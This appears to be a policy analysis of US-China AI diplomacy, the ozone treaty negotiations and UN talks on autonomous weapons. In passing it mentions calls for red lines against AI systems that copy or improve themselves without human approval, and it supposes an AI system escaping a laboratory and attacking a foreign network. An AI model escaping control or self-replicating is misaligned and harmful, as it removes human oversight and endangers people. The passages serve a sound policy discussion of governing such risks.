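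The positions of the US and Chinese governments are awkward for supporters of a binding agreement between the two countries. The US government accepts talks with China as long as they do not lead to global rules, while China would prefer that countries write those rules at the UN. Neither government has publicly described their talks as a place to negotiate limits on frontier AI.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

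The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They issued separate accounts and no joint text. In its account, the United States raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and in its own, China objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from risks towards politics and trade. Ryan Hass, another former US official, calls the meeting "shambolic" in his conversation with Edelman, and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda. The two countries did not hold a second round.

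In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It is still the clearest statement on military AI that both have put in writing.

MacCarthy and Schonander note, however, that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither country's policy depended on the other's. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce the principle, but each already had its own reasons for following it. The statement also does not cover how either country may develop AI or use it to choose targets for other weapons.

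### Unofficial talks between experts

Unofficial contacts continued while official ones started and stopped. In what diplomats call Track II dialogues, academics, former officials and other experts meet without representing their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for about seven years. Edelman says it rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

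The participants can explore ideas that officials would find too risky to raise, because governments can deny any connection with them. They also have more time. Edelman, who has worked in government, says officials cannot spend a hundred hours discussing one question or write fifty pages on each part of it. Hass adds that some meetings achieve nothing, while others make quick progress.

Scientists have held similar meetings. At one in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Their governments did not adopt these limits.

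It is hard to tell how much the unofficial talks influence governments. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of which uses of AI in national security the two countries might accept. Two months later, Bessent said the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The experts may have helped make agreement easier, but the idea was already familiar from Lima.

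### Beijing, May 2026

Official interest revived in spring 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the change to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems, but none was Chinese.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. His statement did not include any subjects or dates for the dialogue.

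Bessent was more specific, saying the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist or criminal groups. He evidently meant a procedure rather than a treaty, which nobody had proposed. Guo's short statement mentioned neither best practices nor non-state actors, so Bessent's account was the only evidence for this part of the agreement.

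### Washington, September 2026

The September summit produced more written results. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before and focused on a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results.

The lists share two points about AI. The countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts these seventh of eight.

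The White House also wrote that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China's list still used "AI". The choice of term matters little, but the two governments described even a simple agreement about vocabulary differently.

Neither Stan nor Berkowitz could find an explanation of what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese network, such a channel could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not require the laboratory to change how it tests its systems.

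After the summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from getting worse.

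### Shenzhen, November 2026

The next round of the dialogue was due by November. The Korea Times, in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), took this to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. If so, the dialogue was still far from the regular meetings of specialists that MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. The account mentions neither an agreement on military AI nor progress on the incident channel. Trump used the occasion to oppose global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China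 Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent made the claim of a military agreement in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover an AI system that picks a single target, while the second might allow thousands of automated strikes once a commander had approved the campaign.

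A careful negotiator would resolve that difference. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's account may well be accurate, since China had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. But without a shared text, neither government could show that the other had broken its commitment.

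Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had also tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

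### Objections and replies

Critics object first that about 190 governments would have no say. Edelman heard this often at a UN conference in Geneva in summer 2026, where people from poorer countries felt they were "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI". Many wanted a single international body, perhaps like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Supporters can reply that limits on frontier development would fall mainly on the two countries negotiating them, and that other states would gain some safety and give up little. Edelman also expects talks between the two to exist alongside wider forums. MacCarthy and Schonander think their expert meetings could grow into an international network, as long as it did not make regulations.

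The reply works well for a limit on training, but the two governments have shown more interest in keeping powerful models away from other people. If they did this by restricting access to the best models, companies and universities in Kenya or Brazil would lose tools they had not misused. ICAS reports that Chinese regulators were already considering limits on foreign access, including access to models that anyone can now download. Other states would have good reason to want to join those talks.

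A second worry is that either president could drop the arrangement. The dialogue and the channel are based on two lists of summit results and have no treaty or permanent staff. The Geneva talks ended after one meeting. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted before the September summit that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious after the November elections. He expected the talks to produce only "toothless risk management clauses".

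A binding text would not remove this danger entirely, because governments can also leave treaties, as the United States did with the Paris climate agreement. The two countries returned to the subject under a different US president, which suggests that their interest does not depend on one leader. Still, without a permanent host like UNEP, officials have to rebuild the process around each summit.

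The most serious objection to direct talks is that neither government has accepted a limit on its own AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander would answer that asking for a limit now would ruin the talks, and that information about testing is useful even without one. This is a fair defence of the dialogue, since better testing could prevent accidents in both countries, but it gives little support to the claim that direct talks are the best route to binding restraint.

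It is also unclear what the two sides would trade. According to Chen, China most wants access to technology and looser export controls, and the United States will not compromise on either. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips out of the talks so that a larger quarrel doesn't take over, which makes sense for a technical exchange. But a government that accepts a burdensome limit usually wants something in return, even if only an equal limit on the other side. Supporters of an arms-control agreement would eventually have to bring chips, inspections or both back into the talks.

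### The main producers in the ozone talks

The ozone negotiations support the premise that a few large producers can determine whether limits work, because the Montreal Protocol would have struggled to enter into force without the United States and the European Community. Both first proposed terms that would have required little of them, much as McGuire wants tighter constraints on China than on the United States.

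But Washington and Brussels bargained inside a wider forum, where Lang and Tolba could write the compromise texts. In the US-China talks, any draft has to come from one of the rivals. The ozone talks also let other governments win concessions, such as the ten-year delay for developing countries. A private deal between Washington and Brussels might have left those countries outside the treaty and free to expand their production.

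Direct talks and a wider forum can work together. In 2024, the year of the Geneva talks and the Lima statement, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. In principle, they could first settle the numbers that are hardest to agree on and then bring a draft to other states. The US government's current objections to global governance rule this out, though China might welcome it.

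The comparison would also be limited whichever forum hosted AI talks, because the American and European governments negotiating over refrigerants and spray cans were mostly military allies, and neither side feared that a larger share of the CFC market would help the other win a war.

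## Whether the host or the participants' interests made the ozone treaty possible

The United States and the European Community argued about CFCs for five years before they agreed on a cut. People who took part in the talks or studied them later still disagree about whether UNEP or the producers' changing interests made the agreement possible. The answer matters to anyone who wants a similar host for AI talks.

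UNEP was running the talks, with Tolba in charge, both in January 1985, when negotiators could not choose between two texts, and in September 1987, when they adopted a 50% cut. UNEP's presence therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the treaty, though what it did in those 32 months may be part of it.

### Diplomats and scientists

Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, thinks the treaty was far from inevitable. In *Contrasting Approaches* (1999), he recalls that the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union together made two-thirds of the world's CFCs and opposed strong limits. Most other governments were indifferent, and industry warned that restrictions would endanger nearly $400 billion of investment. Scientists could not yet show that CFCs had thinned the ozone layer, and they advised him not to rely on the Antarctic hole. He credits the breakthrough to leadership by the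 United States and by UNEP under Tolba, whom developing countries trusted.

But much of the persuasion Benedick describes took place outside UNEP's meetings. The State Department quietly cultivated Belgium, Denmark and West Germany to weaken the Community's common position, and sent teams to win over Japan and the Soviet Union. It also sent American environmentalists to encourage British ones to raise embarrassing questions in Parliament. The British government formally protested about Benedick's part in this. Japan and the Soviet Union sided with the United States at Montreal, which left the Community isolated, and it compromised. Benedick ran this campaign, so he has reason to rate it highly, but the British protest suggests that his opponents also thought it mattered. His account is mainly about what a determined large producer can do. UNEP's role was to keep everyone in the same talks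 while the pressure built.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gives more weight to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, which he calls an epistemic community. He argues that its members gathered evidence, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded some officials and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. This helps to explain how officials in several countries came to take an invisible danger seriously.

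The two accounts overlap a good deal. A chart of Haas's network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Benedick himself and Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who briefed the working group in 1984. Neither account explains well why the same science persuaded the US government much earlier than the British government.

### Vulnerability and the cost of cutting

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, try to predict a government's position from how badly the pollution would harm its country and how much it would cost the country to cut it. They expect a country that faces serious harm and low costs to be a "pusher" that demands strict rules, and one that faces little harm and high costs to be a "dragger". If both are high, the government is torn and they call it an "intermediate", and if both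 are low, it is a "bystander".

They tested the scheme on the ozone talks and on European talks about acid rain. In the ozone case, it fitted most countries well but two important ones badly. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end.

Falling costs could explain part of this, since a government may accept a limit it once opposed if industry finds a cheap substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was earning less from CFCs and saw international rules as a way to open more profitable markets for alternative chemicals. West Germany's position is harder to explain by cost alone, and its government was also one of those Benedick's team was trying to win over.

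### Barrett's figures for a country acting alone

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), the economist Scott Barrett uses estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to compare what the United States stood to gain by acting with other countries and by acting alone. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reproduces these estimates. Monetary amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars.

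| | No controls | The US makes the cuts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits to the US | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent, even if no other country had done anything. It therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by leaving the effort to others even though all would be better off if everyone contributed.

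If the United States had acted alone, its cuts would have prevented about a third of the expected ozone loss by 2050 but almost none by 2100, because other countries' use of CFCs would have kept growing. It therefore still had a strong reason to want a treaty, since other countries' cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to it and added nothing to its costs. The fund that later helped developing countries comply began with about $400 million from all donors together, a tiny fraction of that benefit.

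The same figures imply a weakness in the American bargaining position. The United States could not plausibly threaten to keep using CFCs until Europe gave them up, because doing so would mainly have hurt Americans. It needed another way to pressure countries that held out, and the Protocol's trade restrictions provided one.

The estimates are very uncertain. They assume that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, and they give a lot of weight to harm in the distant future. Sunstein also adapts a Canadian study that covers the world up to 2060. It estimates benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion, so the world gains less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. But unilateral cuts would still have been worthwhile even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixtyfold.

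The EPA's final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which includes a case where only the United States acts, came out eleven months after the Montreal conference. But White House economists had reached a similar conclusion earlier. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the economists' study helped settle the argument inside the administration, and President Reagan overruled opposition in his Cabinet.

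The economists' analysis dates from mid-May 1987, about two weeks after Tolba issued his draft in Geneva. They estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075, and that a further 30% cut would prevent about 79,000 more. These were the same steps as in Tolba's draft, so the economists were calculating American interests in a proposal that had come out of UNEP's talks.

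Daniel Magraw, in a reply to Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as a method and suggested that governments may act on other considerations. Sunstein accepts that moral concerns and lobbying can outweigh cost-benefit calculations. In 1982 some members of the US delegation said they would not have banned CFC aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. A country's interest in a limit depends on what its officials believe at the time, and the scientists Haas describes could influence those beliefs.

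### Why the producers still needed a treaty

Barrett's table explains why the United States wanted limits but not why other governments accepted them. Sunstein thinks the case for limits was less clear for most of them. The European Community at first wanted only a freeze, and developing countries needed money and extra time. Many countries cut their CFC use sooner and further than the Protocol required. This could mean the limits suited them anyway, though Sunstein concedes that some may have acted early because they knew the treaty was coming.

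Barrett's view allows that good negotiators can make a difference. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, because no authority can force a state to join or stay. Each party must find it better to stay and comply than to leave. Threats against outsiders help only if the parties would carry them out, and punishing a trading partner usually hurts both sides.

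The ozone treaty's trade restrictions were credible because its members worried that CFC production would move to countries outside it, so enforcing the restrictions would also protect their own industries. Payments to developing countries made it fairer to threaten them with exclusion. When Russia later seemed likely to break its obligations, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked.

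In a 2009 pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange, Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone talks "unusually favorable" but says the treaty's design "made a huge difference". He praises its permanent cuts, which gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes, and its limits on consumption as well as production. His account does little to support the view that interests explain everything. It isn't much evidence that the host mattered either, since the same clauses could have worked if negotiators had written them somewhere else.

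### Mercury and plastics

UNEP has since hosted talks on other subjects, including mercury. The United States opposed a binding mercury treaty for years and changed its position in 2009, after a new president took office. UNEP's Governing Council then agreed to open negotiations. Governments adopted the Minamata Convention on Mercury in October 2013, and it entered into force in 2017. Mercury poisons people near its source as well as far away, and manufacturers already had substitutes for many uses, so many governments had good domestic reasons to limit it. UNEP was available as a host before 2009, but negotiations began only after the United States dropped its opposition.

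The plastics talks have gone much worse. Governments began work on a treaty in 2022 and gave themselves two years to finish it, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Premium Beauty News' *Plastic pollution* (2026) reports that the negotiations collapsed in August 2025 after opposition from oil-producing countries.

Governments have continued the process. Jennifer D.'s *Traité plastique* (2026) reported that they elected a new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano, in February 2026 and scheduled informal talks in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July. Formal negotiations are due to resume there in March 2027. Ocean Conservancy, in *A Gut Punch* (2026), expects the heads of delegations to meet in January to prepare.

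Cordano has used much the same method as Lang and Tolba, consulting the heads of delegations privately and then writing a text himself, with options for the articles they disagree about. But this time the main producers oppose controls. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on it, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* (2026). The European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste.

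The latest draft includes optional wording that would exclude production limits. One campaigner told the Associated Press that the document "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano answers that everybody has to be able to accept the final treaty. A chair who needs the consent of governments that reject limits may have to offer them a text without any. Tolba could propose cuts in 1987 partly because one of the largest producers was asking for deeper ones.

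### Climate talks outside UNEP

In December 1990 the UN General Assembly created its own committee to negotiate a climate convention, even though UNEP had organised the ozone talks and helped to found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject. The usual explanation is that developing countries saw climate as a question of economic development as much as of the environment, and wanted it negotiated in a forum where they all had a seat. This fits Benedick's description of the problem, in which limits on greenhouse gases would affect energy, farming, forests and transport, and so the prospects of poor countries in general.

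Talks in the new forum moved quickly at first. They opened in February 1991, and more than 150 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992. Benedick considers this convention stronger than the Vienna Convention because industrialised countries have to report on their policies and the parties must regularly review whether their commitments are adequate.

Binding limits were much harder to agree on, and harder still to enforce. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that nearly every country had joined the climate convention and compliance was perfect, but that it required no cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did require cuts from industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target, which its government had given up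 on meeting.

In the climate talks, Europe pushed for cuts and the United States resisted, largely the reverse of their positions in the ozone talks. Sunstein attributes the American reversal to cost, since prominent studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than the country would gain. The move from UNEP to the General Assembly cannot easily explain why both sides changed position.

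Benedick and Barrett think that the difficulty of the subject made failure likely, and that negotiators made it worse through avoidable mistakes in design. Benedick complains that the targets they bargained over in Kyoto had no basis in science or economics. Barrett thinks the negotiators should have worked out what they could enforce before they discussed numbers.

These comparisons cover only four cases, and the climate talks differed from the ozone talks in both host and subject, so it is impossible to separate the two effects. UNEP also changed somewhat as a host, since Tolba left in 1992 and many more governments now take part. The plastics talks are good evidence that UNEP's involvement is not enough to produce limits. However, no comparable ozone talks took place without UNEP, so it is impossible to tell whether governments would have reached an agreement without it.

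### What a host can add when interests are mixed

A table like Barrett's for frontier AI would probably look quite different. Cutting CFCs cost the United States the same whether or not other countries joined in. But the United States and China each fear falling behind in AI, so either would lose more from a limit if it acted alone. Each would need an agreement more than the United States did in 1987 but have less reason to go first, and a host could not remove their fear of falling behind by organising meetings.

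A host is most useful when some important governments want limits, others are undecided and none is sure what the rest would accept. The host can then give them a common text to negotiate from. Officials at home can work out the costs and benefits of a specific proposal, as the White House economists did, and a government may find it easier to accept a number from a chairman than from a rival.

A deadline can also force an undecided government to settle its position, as the February 1987 session seems to have done with the European Community. But the plastics negotiators missed their two-year deadline, so a date alone achieves little when powerful governments would be content with no agreement.

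The most valuable thing a host provides may be a forum the parties can return to after talks fail or produce a weak first agreement. The ozone treaty's parties first met in Helsinki in spring 1989, where they endorsed four expert panels and created working groups on amendments and on funding for developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Protection of the ozone layer* (1989). By then, European producers were beginning to see a market in substitutes. The parties could act on that change quickly, and they agreed on a complete phase-out in London the following year.

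## What the military AI talks show about consensus and going ahead without the major powers

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, already longer than UNEP took to get from a research plan to the Montreal Protocol. Russia, China and the United States all take part, so the talks are a good test of whether a forum that includes the main military powers can agree on binding rules. If it can't, other governments have to decide whether rules made without those powers are worth having. They made that choice before, over landmines and cluster munitions.

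The REAIM conferences deal with military AI more broadly, from planning and intelligence to weapons. They ask for much less than a treaty would, and no government can veto their texts.

### Three REAIM conferences

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM conference in The Hague in February 2023. Its "Call to Action" invited governments to write national strategies for military AI, follow international law and keep humans responsible for what the systems do. It does not seem to have been meant to slow the adoption of military AI, since it also warned that armed forces could be at a disadvantage if they adopted AI too slowly.

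Press accounts differ on whether China endorsed this text. Both China and the United States did, according to news reports from The Hague at the time and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. The confusion may come from the second conference, in Seoul in September 2024, where the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" and China did not. The Blueprint was more specific and included calls for governments to test military AI carefully, stop it from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction and keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

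The third conference met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its "Pathways to Action" asked governments to test military AI systems throughout their lives, adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, and help users make informed decisions. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed it at first. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40 endorsements, compared with more than 50 for the Hague text and more than 60 for the Seoul text. Spain's official list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), later reached 45 governments. It includes three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States or China. Thirty-one of the 45 are members of the Council of Europe.

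REAIM's expert commission made five main recommendations in 2025, and the A Coruña text included two of them. It left out the other three: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help governments with less experience. RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The conference ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth or who would host it.

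REAIM's decline suggests that the consensus rule does not fully explain the lack of agreement on military AI. No country at A Coruña could block the text, and endorsing it created no legal duty, but the two largest military powers, the United States and China, still stayed out. RSIS points to worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, and also between Washington and Europe over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. The US refusal may therefore have had as much to do with its relations with the other governments taking part as with military AI.

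The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026. RSIS sees the General Assembly work as a way to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries, not as a rival process.

### Twelve years of expert meetings

The weapons talks began as three informal annual meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 the CCW's parties replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in CCW 2025). The experts therefore had to list what a future document might contain without deciding whether it would be binding.

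The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, kept the agreed wording in a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. In September 2025, 42 states announced that they were ready to start negotiating from this text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still included the usual warning that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did.

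The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chairman later told a preparatory meeting (UN (2026)). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) gives a detailed account of what they agreed:

- Armed forces should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible.
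- They should guard against biased data and against people trusting the machine too much.
- Humans remain responsible for how they use these weapons and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.

Under the report's definition, a weapon is not autonomous if the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the time. A missile that steers itself to a building a commander has picked would not count as autonomous.

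Most of these points explain how to follow existing laws. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the experts had agreed only on general principles, not on any prohibitions. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but was left out of the report. Consensus produced useful advice for armed forces but did not require them to give up any weapon.

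### Support for a treaty, and the American alternative

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution asking the CCW to begin negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, including China's. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

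The 163 governments that voted for the resolution did not necessarily all want binding rules, because it asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) puts support for legally binding rules at around 100 countries, close to the 98 that Stop Killer Robots counted halfway through the November conference. If all of these countries were parties to the CCW, they would still be a large majority of its 128 members.

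Some governments' positions are unclear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, describes European and NATO states, China and Iran as supporting, or at least willing to accept, a new protocol. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Both descriptions can be true if some of these governments did not want a treaty but would not have stopped others from negotiating one.

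In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that governments can update a voluntary document as technology and military practice change, and can follow it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Wanting flexibility is reasonable, but a binding treaty can also be flexible, as the ozone treaty's adjustments show. Even if autonomy can protect civilians, states could still ban unpredictable weapons, since an army that cares about accuracy has little use for them.

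Governments brought three main proposals for the experts' next mandate. The details below come from 日本時事新聞 and Løvold.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
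| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's committees | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Mandate that the conference adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. Reuters reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced the chairman, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, to cancel some formal meetings. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review the convention, which was the purpose of the meeting. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at Thöni because several countries that had not joined the convention were excluded from the negotiations.

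Løvold traced how the wording of the mandate changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up a little more with each draft, moving from a protocol to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

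At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft text proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the reference to negotiations and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and both were removed by 3:30. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was stalling deliberately, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Løvold blames both countries. The American paper of 4 November partly supports him, since the United States had asked for a non-binding result. But a government that opposes a treaty but seeks compromise is easier to negotiate with than one that blocks the agenda.

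The final mandate gives the experts two years to write an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. They must agree on both by consensus. They will meet for five days from 1 March 2027 and for another five from 30 August. The convention's small support office will get one extra full-time employee.

Thöni called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also welcomed it, though she accepted that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC had jointly called for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

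The weapons talks have made some progress. In 2023 the experts were given a mandate to draw up a list of elements, and their new mandate is to draw up the document itself. But they first have to agree on whether they are writing a protocol, whereas UNEP's working group knew after 1985 that it had to prepare one.

### How much the consensus rule explains

If a majority could have decided, the conference would almost certainly have ordered negotiations on a protocol, so the consensus rule is the immediate reason for the weak mandate. It is less clear how much a protocol would have limited Russia or the United States, the two governments that blocked it. CCW protocols bind only the states that join them, and both governments could have refused to ratify.

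They may have expected such rules to affect them anyway. A treaty could make their allies reluctant to buy autonomous weapons or to fight alongside forces that use them, and could make using these weapons more embarrassing. Russia's effort to remove a single verb suggests that it thought a treaty could harm its interests even if it did not join.

The CCW has produced binding rules by consensus before. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. Armed forces had little need for such weapons, and the protocol let them keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance. The last CCW protocol, adopted in 2003, dealt mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Consensus seems to work when the major powers have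 little desire for the weapon, but many of them now want autonomous weapons.

Supporters of strict rules can use the veto too. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China were willing to accept a CCW protocol that would have allowed many cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it because most had already joined a treaty that banned these weapons. They might have lost a majority vote.

### Leaving the forum: landmines and cluster munitions

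In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Delegates settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean border. It did not get them and refused to sign, but 122 other states signed that December. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines.

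Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After a CCW conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006, Norway invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007, where 46 of them promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. Negotiators adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008.

Each treaty took at most fifteen months from the first meeting to an agreed text. Bot Mutiny reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition treaty, gave the same figure in November 2026 when she dismissed the American plan to spend five years on autonomous weapons. The talks could move quickly partly because the governments that disagreed with the aim were absent or had no veto.

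The UN can also adopt a treaty without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The vote of October 2026 suggests that supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also win a majority there, though many of the 163 might not vote for a binding text that the major powers rejected.

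### What the two treaties changed for countries outside them

Russia, China, India and the United States never joined either treaty. The *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly report by campaigners, still found that countries that stayed out had changed considerably. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and by the early 2020s only about a dozen did. Most of those that stopped had joined the mine ban treaty, but Egypt, Israel and Nepal stopped without joining. Open trade in these mines almost disappeared.

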